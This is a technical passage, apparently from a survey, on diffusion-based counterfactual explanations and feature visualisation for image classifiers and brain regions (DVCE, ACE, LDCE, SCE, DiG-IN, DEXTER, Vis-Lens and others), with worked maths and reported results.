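To steer a diffusion model towards a class, one needs the score of noisy images given that class. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + η · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The diffusion model supplies the first part and the tested network the second. With a guidance scale η of 1 this is exactly Bayes' rule, and a larger η gives the network more influence. Because the score is the predicted noise divided by −√(1−αₜ), guidance amounts to correcting the predicted noise:

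ε̂_guided = ε̂ − η · √(1−αₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The tested network learnt from clean photographs, but xₜ is noisy. One could train a separate classifier on noisy images, but the results would show what that classifier responds to rather than what the tested network responds to. Augustin and colleagues instead give the tested network the predicted clean image x̂₀ and use p(y | x̂₀) in place of p(y | xₜ). The gradient runs back through the tested network to x̂₀, then through the diffusion model to xₜ.

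One step is easy to work out for an "image" that consists of a single number. Suppose clean values follow a standard normal distribution, αₜ is 0.5, so that half the signal variance remains, and the noisy value xₜ is 1. Noisy values then follow a standard normal distribution too, and its score at 1 is −1. The predicted noise is √0.5 × 1 = 0.71, and the predicted clean value is

x̂₀ = (1 − 0.71 × 0.71) / 0.71 = 0.71

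If the network's log-probability for y rises linearly with the clean value, with a slope of 1, the guidance term is 0.71, because x̂₀ is always 0.71 times xₜ. (A real log-probability can rise linearly only over a limited range.) With η = 1, the total score is −0.29, the corrected noise is 0.21, and the predicted clean value rises from 0.71 to 1.21.

In this case the guidance term is exact. Many clean values could have produced xₜ = 1, and they follow a normal distribution with mean 0.71 and variance 0.5. The correct p(y | xₜ) is the average of p(y | x₀) over that distribution, whereas the approximation evaluates p(y | x₀) only at the mean. Because the log-probability is linear, the two differ by a constant factor, e^0.25, which disappears from the gradient of the logarithm.

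A real network isn't linear, so the approximation can go badly wrong. Suppose the network assigns y exactly when the clean value exceeds 1. A slight change at 0.71 doesn't affect the decision, so the gradient is zero and the guidance does nothing. Yet given xₜ, the clean value has about a 34% chance of exceeding 1, and the correct guidance term is 1.08. With images the problem is probably worst in the early steps, when x̂₀ is a blurred average unlike anything in the network's training data. The sampler makes another approximation by adding the guidance as a shift in the mean of a normal distribution. Augustin and colleagues note that this is accurate only if the guiding function has low curvature, and that this condition is hard to verify.

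Their method, DVCE, also has to keep the result close to the original photograph. It starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph and subtracts the gradient of the image's distance to the original. It rescales the class and distance gradients to a fixed length, with weights of 0.1 and 0.15, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. After this rescaling, Bayes' rule no longer describes the outcome. Under Bayes' rule, the network's gradient shrinks as the target class becomes certain, but the rescaled gradient stays the same size. A confidence of 0.99 is therefore no sign that the image is a typical member of the class. DiG-IN, a later method by the same first author, searches the generator's inputs instead.

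Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with an adapted version of Blended Diffusion, an earlier guided method that needed separate tuning for each image. They used both methods to explain the same adversarially trained network. Twenty machine-learning researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 62% of the DVCE images and 39% of the Blended Diffusion images. But they called 52% of the Blended Diffusion images realistic, against 35% for DVCE. Blended Diffusion often failed to add the target class, and a photograph that has hardly changed looks realistic. Such a photograph also scores well on FID, so Augustin and colleagues measured the distance between the counterfactuals and photographs of the target classes, leaving out the classes of the original images. DVCE's images were closer, at 17.6 against 27.9 for Blended Diffusion.

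### Why guidance can fail

The diffusion model does not rule out adversarial changes. Augustin and colleagues started from a photograph of a ladybird and guided the diffusion model with an ordinary Swin transformer, a widely used vision network. The picture hardly changed, but the network classified it as a weevil with 99% confidence. Evaluating the network on the denoised image did not prevent this.

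This is probably because a faint perturbation barely changes the image's probability, so the diffusion model's part of the score hardly counteracts it. Once many tiny changes have made the network confident, the objective does not require a visible change, and the distance term penalizes one.

DVCE's remedy is to bring in a second classifier, an adversarially trained one, whose gradient contains more visible structure. Let v be the gradient of the tested network and w that of the robust helper, both rescaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it projects w onto a cone of 30° around v, which gives the direction

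u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, again rescaled to length 1. If v and w are perpendicular, u is 0.87 v + 0.50 w. A small step along u still raises the tested network's log-probability, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) object that the resulting images mostly show what the helper responds to. They measured the angle between the two gradients while making 100 counterfactuals. It exceeded 60° in about 98% of cases, so DVCE uses the projection nearly all the time. Such large angles are unsurprising, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Farid and colleagues also show examples in which removing the tested network barely changed the picture.

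Most of what v contributes is invisible, so the viewer sees mainly the part of u that comes from the helper, even though u lies much closer to v than to w. DVCE's own tests fit this explanation. With cones of 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class, while with 30° they all showed some.

The tested network has some influence on the image. For the class "granny smith", the helper's own counterfactuals contained text, presumably because of labels in the training photographs. The DVCE images for the Swin transformer and another ordinary network contained no text, although DVCE used the same helper. Still, a DVCE image is weak evidence about a tested network unless one compares it with the image the helper produces alone.

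### Attacking through the denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoid the helper. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts a filter F in front of the tested network. F adds noise to the image up to a chosen level and then lets the diffusion model remove it step by step. The attack adjusts x′ to minimise

L(f(F(x′)), y) + λ · d(x′, x)

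and its gradient runs back through every denoising step.

A single wave in the image shows why this suppresses fine patterns. Suppose the wave's strength varies across photographs with variance s², measured on a scale where the noise has variance 1, and follows a normal distribution. A change in the wave then survives noising and ideal denoising, on average, in the proportion

αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

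With α = 0.9, a coarse wave with s² = 1 keeps 90% of the change, while a fine wave with s² = 0.0001 keeps less than a thousandth. Fine patterns in x′ hardly reach the network, so the attack gains almost nothing by adding them. Real denoisers also restore fine detail that fits the surrounding picture, but the same logic applies to patterns that don't fit.

The filter also alters details irrelevant to the decision, such as hair in a picture of a smile. ACE therefore marks the region where the attack changed the image most and uses the diffusion model to redraw only that region, so that it fits the untouched photograph around it.

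On face photographs and traffic scenes, at least 95% of the counterfactuals flipped the decision. One control experiment suggests that the filter does not remove every adversarial effect. ACE shortens the denoising schedule during the attack to save computation. For smiles, 99.97% of the images flipped the decision when Jeanneret and colleagues denoised them with the shortened schedule, compared with 93.4% with the full one. Some of the flips therefore depended on the exact filter used during the attack.

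Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two findings on real photographs. Many counterfactuals that changed "young" to "old" contained a frown, and when one person frowned for a second photograph, the classifier's label changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals linked smiling with high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up increased its confidence. These single cases don't show how common the errors are, but they show that the counterfactuals can lead to correct predictions about real photographs, which is better evidence of faithfulness than any image-quality score.

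### How much noise to add

DVCE and ACE both begin by adding noise to a photograph, and the amount of noise limits how much can change. The diffusion model can redraw whatever the noise hides, but what remains visible constrains the new image. When α goes from 0.9 (light noise) to 0.1 (heavy noise), the frequency at which noise and photograph have equal power drops ninefold. For example, if light noise hides only waves above 45 cycles per image, heavy noise hides everything above 5. Light noise therefore allows new texture, such as stripes on a horse, while heavy noise also allows a new shape or layout.

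Augustin and colleagues compared starting points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way into the noising process. They chose half as the best compromise between staying close to the photograph and showing features of the new class. ACE uses much less noise, 5 steps out of 25 or 50 on faces, because Jeanneret and colleagues wanted the filter alone to leave the class unchanged. As a result, its counterfactuals vary less than those of DiME, an earlier method by the same group that alters the image more. The average perceptual distance between counterfactuals for the same photograph was 0.11 for ACE and 0.21 for DiME, though some of DiME's variety came from backgrounds that should have stayed the same.

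The noise level therefore also determines what a probe can reveal. A lightly noised photograph keeps the outline of an object, so it is unlikely to show that a network relies on that outline. This may be one reason ACE did worse on ImageNet. When it turned zebras into sorrels (brown horses) and sorrels into zebras, between 47% and 81% of the images flipped the decision, depending on the distance measure. Jeanneret and colleagues instead attribute the weaker results to ImageNet classifiers relying on many factors at once, including the background.

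### Latent diffusion without a robust helper

Farid and colleagues' own method, LDCE, works in the compressed space of a latent diffusion model and uses that model's noise predictions to filter the tested network's gradient. A diffusion model that accepts a class name or a text prompt can predict the noise with and without it. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions gives the model's estimate of the direction that would make the image look more like the class. LDCE compares this direction with the tested network's gradient at each position of the compressed image and sets the gradient to zero where the angle between them exceeds about 50°.

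Unlike DVCE's helper, the filter adds no direction of its own, because it can only delete parts of the tested network's gradient. But it deletes whatever the diffusion model does not associate with the class, which could include a shortcut that only the tested network uses. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the filter reduced the share of images that flipped the decision from 98.4% to 83.1%, while FID improved from 21.7 to 14.0. The lost flips may have been adversarial or may have shown real quirks of the network, and these measurements cannot determine which.

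The errors that Farid and colleagues found with LDCE are more convincing. They changed photographs that the ResNet-50 had misclassified until it gave the right answer. The changes gave young bald eagles white heads, which suggested that the network misses eagles whose heads haven't yet turned white. Other images suggested that it mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. To check, they collected 50 images from the internet for each error, and the network got 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals wrong. Retraining its last layer on half of the images reduced the errors on the other half.

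*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) restricts in advance where the image may change. The method computes an attention map, which estimates how much each part of the photograph contributed to the original class, and then removes the gradient outside the most important region. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, between 98.5% and 100% of the images flipped a ResNet-50's decision. FID ranged from 44 to 63, compared with 68 to 107 for ACE on the same pairs.

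Two features of the method make its images harder to interpret. The diffusion model also receives the name of the target class as a text prompt, so longer fur on a "Persian cat" may come partly from the prompt. And the map shows what mattered for the original class, so it may leave out what matters for the new one. In some images, ACE turned a zebra into a sorrel by adding something like a stable to the background. A mask around the zebra would have prevented that, but the stable is the kind of shortcut that a probe should find. In a test on 100 images, a stricter mask threshold, which left less of the image free to change, also lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

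All these methods are slow. On the same graphics card, Farid and colleagues needed 156 seconds for four LDCE images, 210 seconds for four DVCE images and 184 seconds for one ACE image.

### Why closeness to photographs is not enough

The methods so far treat a change as adversarial if it takes the image off the natural image manifold. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that changes along the manifold can be adversarial too, because the classifier's output has accidental bumps and dips there. The nearest realistic image that flips the decision may sit in one of these dips and reveal nothing about how the network usually behaves.

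They propose three other criteria. Fidelity means that the change is plausible and the network responds to it strongly and robustly. Understandability means that only a few recognisable features change. Sufficiency means that there are several different counterfactuals for the same photograph, because one image can show only one of the reasons for a decision. They care more about whether an image exposes the feature the network uses than about how good it looks.

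The SCE method first trains a smoother copy of the tested network. It then searches for a counterfactual by following the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, which should carry the search past small dips. The search stops when the tested network itself changes its decision. SCE then blocks the changes it has already used and searches again. For a classifier of blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed how masculine or feminine the face looked. The second suggests that the classifier also relies on apparent gender.

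To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of each tested network. The table gives the percentage of successful flips that also flipped the copy. For two of the rows, they added a copyright tag to the face photographs, and the tag tended to appear with one of the labels. The squares are artificial images whose background was a shortcut, and in the tissue slides all malignant samples came from one hospital.

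| Task and tested network | ACE: flips | ACE: shared by copy | SCE: flips | SCE: shared by copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet18 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 81.0 | 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet18 | 51.0 | 80.4 | 91.0 | 97.8 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet18 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 59.0 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Squares, ResNet18 | 3.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| Tissue slides, ResNet18 | 56.5 | 29.2 | 53.0 | 100.0 |

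The low figures for ACE support the argument, since many of its flips failed to carry over even though its images had passed through a diffusion model. On the tissue slides, more than two thirds of the flips failed to carry over to the distilled copy. The comparison with SCE is less fair, because SCE uses one distilled copy in its search and is then evaluated with another.

Bender and colleagues also ran a more independent test of whether the counterfactuals help to repair a network. A simulated user who knew the true features reviewed the images and corrected the training data, and the researchers then retrained the network. With SCE, this removed 70% of the ResNet18's errors on the tagged faces, compared with 38% with ACE. On the tissue slides, it removed 22% with SCE and 7% with ACE. Realism still matters, since removing the diffusion model from SCE on the squares reduced the share of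 flips that carried over from 96% to 41%. When the researchers removed the smooth copy instead, SCE found almost no counterfactuals, with a flip rate of 2%.

### Whether a counterfactual should use shortcuts

Bender and colleagues want counterfactuals to expose a network's shortcuts. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, want to keep shortcuts out of the picture. Their method, CECAS, extends ACE. It trains an autoencoder to divide the tested network's internal features into those that cause the label and those that merely accompany it. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the accompanying features, and the attack pays a penalty whenever that classifier's output changes:

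L(f(F(x′)), y) + α · L_S

Here α is the weight of the penalty L_S, not a noise level.

In dividing the features, Qiao and colleagues assume that the two groups are independent. If that were true, and only the causal features determined the label, the other features would contain no information about it. The auxiliary classifier presumably works in practice because the assumption is false.

For smiles in high-resolution face photographs, CECAS flipped 97.9% of decisions and ACE flipped 77.5%, with FIDs of 3.9 and 5.9. For age, the flip rates were 96.2% for CECAS and 63.5% for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported flip rates of at least 95% for ACE on the same set of faces, so the results depend heavily on the settings. CECAS also did better on three pairs of ImageNet classes, with flip rates of 83% to 100%, compared with 77% to 80% for ACE. Qiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a vision-language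 model, rate the images, and its ratings favored CECAS on seven of eight datasets. But they instructed it to consider whether the changes were causally relevant, so the ratings were partly based on what CECAS was designed to achieve.

The most informative result is that the flip rate fell steadily as Qiao and colleagues increased the penalty. They conclude that shortcuts had caused many of the earlier flips. If so, the tested network uses those shortcuts, and the penalty hides them. In one of their examples, ACE made women look old to the classifier by darkening their chins. They regard this as a flaw and trace it to the link between beards and age in photographs of men. But for someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to, the dark chin may be the most useful part of the picture. CECAS is better suited to a different purpose, such as telling people what they could sensibly change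 to get another decision.

Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, lets the user choose the changes. It inserts a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model's network, and at every step the model estimates which concepts are present in the noisy image. The user can switch a concept on or off, and a mask computed from gradients restricts the change to the relevant region. The researchers report that on face photographs C-VCE matches or exceeds the flip rates of methods that rely on a separate classifier for noisy images, and that its results stay closer to the original.

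This avoids running a classifier on images it was not trained for, because the classifier is now part of the generator and learns from noisy images with it. But the counterfactuals then explain that built-in classifier and are not evidence about a network someone else has trained. They can also involve only concepts the designers listed.

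## Searching the inputs of an image generator

Guidance changes the steps a diffusion model takes to make an image. Another approach leaves those steps unchanged and searches over their inputs. The tested network then receives only finished images, not blurry predictions of them, and every candidate is an image the generator can produce. Researchers did this with an older type of generator in 2016, and DiG-IN, the 2023 method that found CLIP's mistakes about bridges and spoons, does it with Stable Diffusion.

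### Gradients through the whole sampler

DiG-IN uses the sampling rule that adds no randomness, which makes the image a fixed function of the sampler's inputs:

x = D( z₀( z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T ) )

Here z_T is the starting noise, z₀ is the denoised result and D is the decoder that turns it into pixels. C_t is the encoded text prompt at step t, and ∅_t is an encoded empty prompt. Stable Diffusion needs both because it predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

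ε̂ = ε̂(C) + w · ( ε̂(C) − ε̂(∅) )

with w = 3 in DiG-IN. Normally the same two encodings serve at every step. Augustin and colleagues let them differ from step to step, which gives the search more freedom.

Every operation in this chain is differentiable, so the gradient can be carried from the tested network back through the decoder and some 20 to 25 denoising steps to the inputs. Storing all the intermediate results would take more memory than a graphics card has, so the program keeps a few and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. A search takes only 15 to 20 updates, but each one requires running the whole sampler forward and then backpropagating through it.

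Stable Diffusion encodes a prompt as 77 lists of 768 numbers, so 25 steps with two encodings each give about 3 million adjustable numbers, nearly four times as many as there are pixel values in the finished image. With so many adjustable numbers, the realism must come from the generator, which turns most inputs near an ordinary prompt into plausible pictures, and from the short search. In the experiments on disagreeing classifiers, the step size for the starting noise was 0.00025, so each noise value can move by only about 0.004 over 15 updates, while the noise itself has a standard deviation of 1. The step size for the text encodings was 100 times larger, so DiG-IN mostly changes the prompt's encoding, which need not match any words.

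An image from the generator can still contain faint patterns that influence the network. As a precaution, DiG-IN takes 16 random crops of each image, adds slight noise and averages the loss over all the crops. In one example, a photograph of a house finch with "goldfinch" as the target, the plain gradient was noisy and not centred on the bird, while the averaged gradient was centred on it. Augustin and colleagues also argue that diffusion models are known to remove adversarial patterns from images. That argument fits ACE better than DiG-IN, because DiG-IN has no step that adds noise to a finished image and then removes it.

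### Where two classifiers disagree

To find images that one classifier f assigns to class y and another classifier g does not, DiG-IN maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

This objective pushes the search towards unusual images because a typical member of the class scores low. If f gives a typical image a probability of 0.95 and g gives it 0.90, the difference is only 0.05, whereas an odd image with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 scores 0.70.

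The CLIP errors came from searches that started with the prompt "a photograph of a" and the class name, with CLIP as f and a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet as g. The errors follow the wording of the class names. CLIP classified a stone bridge as "steel arch bridge", which matches two of the three words, and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", which matches both. It also classified waffles as "waffle iron", and it classified an image of the words "space bar" in front of outer space as the keyboard key. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer led to the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP and not from its pairing with the ConvNeXt.

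To check the errors on real photographs, Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for descriptions such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". They found many photographs that confirmed the errors for bridges and spoons. The evidence was weaker for the other two cases, because the ConvNeXt also misclassified some waffles and the search found few matching photographs for the space bar.

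The search tool uses a CLIP network to rank photographs by their similarity to the description. It therefore favours photographs that such a network places close to the words "arch bridge", which may make the error look more common than it is. In ImageNet's validation photographs, which do not have this problem, CLIP classified 14% of the viaducts as steel arch bridges.

Another pair consisted of an adversarially trained vision transformer and an ordinary one. Images that only the adversarially trained network recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Images that only the ordinary network recognised had richer textures and altered shapes. This agrees with earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. Stable Diffusion can draw cartoons, so its outputs need not resemble photographs.

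### Neurons for water and sand

DiG-IN excites a neuron by maximising its activation a(x), but the search needs a sensible starting prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that excite the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then generates several images of each object, and the search starts from the object whose images have the highest average activation.

The images optimised for four neurons near the output of an ImageNet classifier all showed water, but of different kinds. Each neuron responded strongly to its own images and not to those of the other three. For two of these neurons, the best prompt the vision-language model could supply was "water". Images generated from that prompt excited them far less than the top training photographs did, while the optimised images excited them more than any training photograph. A single word was evidently too imprecise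 to specify the kind of water each neuron responds to.

The method shows one kind of image that each neuron responds to strongly, and Augustin and colleagues do not aim to list them all. Because the search starts from objects in the top five photographs, it can miss others.

DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph, hold the object fixed and let the background change. This linked a "fiddler crab" neuron to sand, and the network's confidence in the class changed greatly as sand appeared or disappeared. In a comparison by Augustin and colleagues, an earlier attack that adjusts pixels directly activated the same neuron more strongly, but its images consisted mostly of artificial patterns and usually lowered the network's confidence that they showed a fiddler crab.

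The attack gives a better idea of how strongly the neuron can respond. But its patterns presumably disturb many other neurons too, so it is a poor guide to what happens when this neuron becomes more active in response to an image of an actual beach.

Augustin and colleagues got their clearest result by starting from pictures of the wrong class. Earlier work had found a direction in a network's activations that contributed to the class "great white shark" but seemed to respond to water. DiG-IN altered pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to increase the activation along this direction. The surface of the water changed, and the network classified both pictures as great white sharks, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing resembling a shark had appeared.

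### Counterfactuals from edited prompts

A counterfactual must stay close to a given photograph, so DiG-IN first looks for inputs that reproduce it. A vision-language model writes a caption, such as "an image of a dog at the beach", and an inversion procedure finds starting noise and empty-prompt encodings that recreate the picture. DiG-IN then replaces "dog" with the target class, say "cat", and reuses the original attention maps, which record where each word influenced the image, to preserve the layout. From there the search maximises

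log p_f(y | x) − d(x, x̂)

where x̂ is the original photograph. The distance d is a weighted sum of squared differences, one in pixels and one in the compressed image. The pixel part is

Σ (1 − S) · (x − x̂)²

S is a mask with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere, so a dog can change colour completely without penalty, while changes to the beach are heavily penalised. This suits large changes of shape and colour better than a distance that counts every pixel equally. But if the network recognises dogs partly by the beach, this counterfactual is unlikely to show it, which was also a drawback of Luu and colleagues' mask.

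Another complication is that the prompt contains the name of the target class before the tested network has any influence. In one example, changing "Walker hound" to "redbone", another breed, produced a dog that the network gave a 0.00 probability of being a redbone. The search raised that probability to 0.99. The network clearly influences the result, and the images also differed between four tested classifiers. But much of the new dog comes from what Stable Diffusion associates with the word "redbone", so users can see the network's contribution by comparing the picture before and after the search.

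Augustin and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to compare these counterfactuals with those of DVCE, the guided method from 2022, on 30 randomly chosen examples.

| Judgement | DiG-IN (%) | DVCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 76.0 | 40.4 |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 81.3 | 63.7 |
| Changes mainly the object | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| Better of the two | 59.5 | 18.1 |

The difference in realism is large, but it may be due as much to the generator as to the search. Stable Diffusion was trained on far more images than DVCE's diffusion model, which was trained only on ImageNet. The study left out examples in which either method failed to reach a probability of 0.8 for the target class, so it doesn't show how often each method fails. The volunteers judged only the pictures, and nobody tested whether the more realistic ones helped people predict what the network would do.

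### Searching for a prompt

DiG-IN adjusts its inputs to produce one image at a time. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search instead for a prompt that works whatever the starting noise. With G for the generator, z for the noise and t for the prompt, they

maximise E_z[ a( G(z, t) ) ] over t

In the simplest version, t contains one invented word, which is a list of numbers that the search adjusts freely. The program draws new noise at every step, because a prompt optimized with fixed noise would work for that one image and fail on others. The finished prompt can then generate any number of images. Features that appear in only some of them are probably not what excites the unit.

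For CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the search for "bee" produced pictures of flowers without bees. The search for "dog sled" produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and the search for "flagpole" produced American flags. The 2016 generator-based method produced pictures of bees for "bee", which hides the network's reliance on flowers.

Pennisi and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier with a known bias. They trained the classifier to estimate age from photographs of faces in which each age group contained people of only one ethnicity. The pictures the method produced showed those ethnicities. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the bee example because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, although they present the result only through examples.

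In one study, 100 students saw photographs in which the region that excited a unit was highlighted, and rated how much a synthetic image resembled that region. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.40 for the pixel-space attack. Depending on the random seed, the search can get stuck and produce unclear images.

People can't read the meaning of an invented word, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches only real words. Its template has six gaps and begins "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences, supplies the words, and the search adjusts a single vector in front of the sentence to change which words it supplies. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so DEXTER uses a standard smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax.

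The gradient that reached the vector this way was too weak to be useful. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which pulls each gap towards the word that has produced the best average activation so far. This raised the average number of images that the tested network assigned to the target class from 12 in 100 to 75. Prompts with a single gap reached only 44, even with the second loss.

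The next table compares this with simpler prompts for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It shows how many images out of 100, on average, the network assigned to the target class. For 15 of the 30 classes, people had marked the network's five most important features as spurious, meaning part of the surroundings rather than the object. For the other 15, they had marked all five as part of the object.

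| Prompt | Spurious features | Object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes almost entirely from the classes with spurious features. Naming the object works just as well when the network relies on the object itself. If the network relies on the surroundings instead, a picture of the object may lack them, but the search can find words that describe them. The scores varied greatly from class to class, with standard deviations of 31 to 41 points in the first column, so 15 classes are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

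The words DEXTER finds can suggest that a classifier relies on backgrounds. Carnemolla and colleagues applied it to a classifier of land birds and water birds whose training photographs mostly showed each kind in its usual habitat. It found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, none of which names a bird. They then used the words to sort the training photographs by background and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. The retraining needs the labelled photographs, so Carnemolla and colleagues' description of the method as data-free applies only to finding the words.

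### What a prompt cannot specify

Real words make a probe easier to read but limit what it can show. In one study, 100 online participants more often matched DEXTER's images to the highlighted regions by meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture or colour. This would be expected if DiffExplainer's invented word can encode visual detail that has no short English description.

Even an invented word leaves much of the image undetermined. If a unit responds to a vertical edge on the left of the image, a prompt that has to work for all starting noise can hardly specify the edge's position, because the noise largely determines where things appear. Zhou and colleagues prove in general terms that searching only over prompts can lose information about a unit.

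Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, provide a large comparison between written prompts and optimised ones. They looked for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that is not there. A language model wrote 50 prompts per object for scenes likely to cause this mistake. In one version of the method, these prompts served directly as queries to a web-scale collection of photographs. In the other, each prompt was the starting point for a search over the text encoding C of a diffusion model that needs only one denoising step. The search minimised

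−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p_det)

where p("Yes") is the probability that the model reports the object, and p_det is the confidence of a separate detector that the object is present. Without the second term, the search could simply draw the object. The optimised pictures then served as queries.

For PaliGemma, one of the models tested, the written prompts led to about 99,000 misleading photographs in 1,892 groups, and the optimised pictures led to about 222,000 in 3,895 groups. Some of the additional groups would have been hard to think of. PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard in photographs of beads, and another model wrongly detected a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. Some of the gain may come from the retrieval step, since a picture can be a better query for similar pictures than a sentence. People checked 3,800 of the photographs found for PaliGemma with optimised pictures, and 5.2% did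 contain the object.

### Moving a code without a search

All these methods need the tested network's gradient and a new search for every probe. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents Vis-Lens, a method that needs neither and was developed mainly for studying the brain. Vis-Lens learns from a set of photographs and the unit's response r to each one. In the paper, r is the average signal from a region of the visual cortex, standardised so that r = 2 means two standard deviations above average.

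CLIP turns each photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small network called a variational autoencoder learns to turn that list into a latent code z and back. An ordinary autoencoder of this kind draws all codes towards one centre. Vis-Lens has two centres, μ₊ for photographs with positive responses and μ₋ for the rest, and draws codes towards them with a tolerance of

σ = | λ / (r + ε) |

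where λ is a constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty for a distance of 1 from the centre is 1/(2σ²) per dimension. With λ = 1, a photograph with r = 2 has a tolerance of 0.5 and a penalty of 2, while one with r = 0.1 has a tolerance of 10 and a penalty of 0.005. Photographs with extreme responses therefore gather near the two centres, and those with weak responses can lie almost anywhere.

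To change a photograph so that it excites the region more, Vis-Lens moves its code part of the way to the positive centre:

z′ = α · μ₊ + (1 − α) · z

It then decodes z′ into a CLIP embedding, from which Stable Diffusion draws the picture. Moving towards μ₋ should reduce the response.

Zhao and colleagues compare this with BrainACTIV, a 2025 method that fits a linear relationship between CLIP embeddings and responses. BrainACTIV moves an embedding along one direction to raise the response and in the opposite direction to lower it. Vis-Lens also moves the CLIP embedding in a straight line, because it moves the code in a straight line and its decoder is linear. Its movement ends at one fixed point when raising the response and at another when lowering it. Both points are close to the embeddings of real photographs, whereas a step along BrainACTIV's direction can overshoot those embeddings.

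The table gives the average change in predicted response, in standard deviations, and the FID for 2,000 images (a lower FID is better). FFA is the fusiform face area, the region for which Bladon and Bent's images showed facial features.

| Region | Raising: Vis-Lens | Raising: BrainACTIV | Lowering: Vis-Lens | Lowering: BrainACTIV | FID: Vis-Lens | FID: BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA (faces) | 0.89 | 0.98 | −0.58 | −0.48 | 154 | 256 |
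| OFA (faces) | 1.05 | 1.16 | −0.66 | +0.21 | 174 | 216 |
| EBA (bodies) | 0.96 | 1.16 | −0.81 | −0.67 | 137 | 189 |
| OPA (places) | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.82 | −0.17 | 166 | 225 |
| TE2p | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.14 | +0.15 | 173 | 226 |
| IP0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.70 | +0.19 | 173 | 213 |
| IP1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 178 | 200 |

Vis-Lens is better than BrainACTIV at lowering responses. BrainACTIV's images that were meant to lower responses raised them in four of the seven regions. Vis-Lens is not better at raising responses in regions with a well-known preference. For the face area, Vis-Lens images are more realistic by FID but excite the region slightly less. Both differences could arise because Vis-Lens steers its images less strongly, and one result per region for each method is not enough to rule this out. FID also compares whole sets of images, so a set of only faces can score badly against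 varied photographs even if every face looks real.

All these responses are predictions, because Zhao and colleagues showed none of the images to a person in a scanner. A second network, which uses features from the vision model DINO rather than CLIP, estimated how the brain would respond. With a predictor for a different person, the estimated rise for the face area was 0.98 instead of 0.85, so the result does not depend on one person's predictor. But the same pattern could cause errors in both predictors.

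The same procedure works on artificial units, where researchers can measure the response directly. For a unit in the middle of a convolutional network, the ten most exciting photographs showed insects on green plants. Vis-Lens produced images that fitted this pattern better than BrainACTIV's and excited the unit more. For a unit in a vision transformer, Vis-Lens again produced the stronger response, but it was harder to name what the images had in common. Zhao and colleagues show only a few examples of each. Vis-Lens learns only from recorded responses to photographs, so it is unlikely to find a strong response to anything those photographs do not already suggest.

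## Activation against realism as an optimisation problem

Every method so far balances a stronger response from the unit against a more realistic image, and most set that balance with a weight that the researcher picks by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues formulate the tradeoff as a problem with an exact solution. They look for a distribution of images, q, to draw probes from, instead of a single image. The solution is the q closest to the distribution of photographs, p, among all distributions whose average activation is at least m, a level the researcher chooses. They treat average activation as a measure of faithfulness and closeness to p as a measure of interpretability.

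### The tilted distribution

Their measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ]

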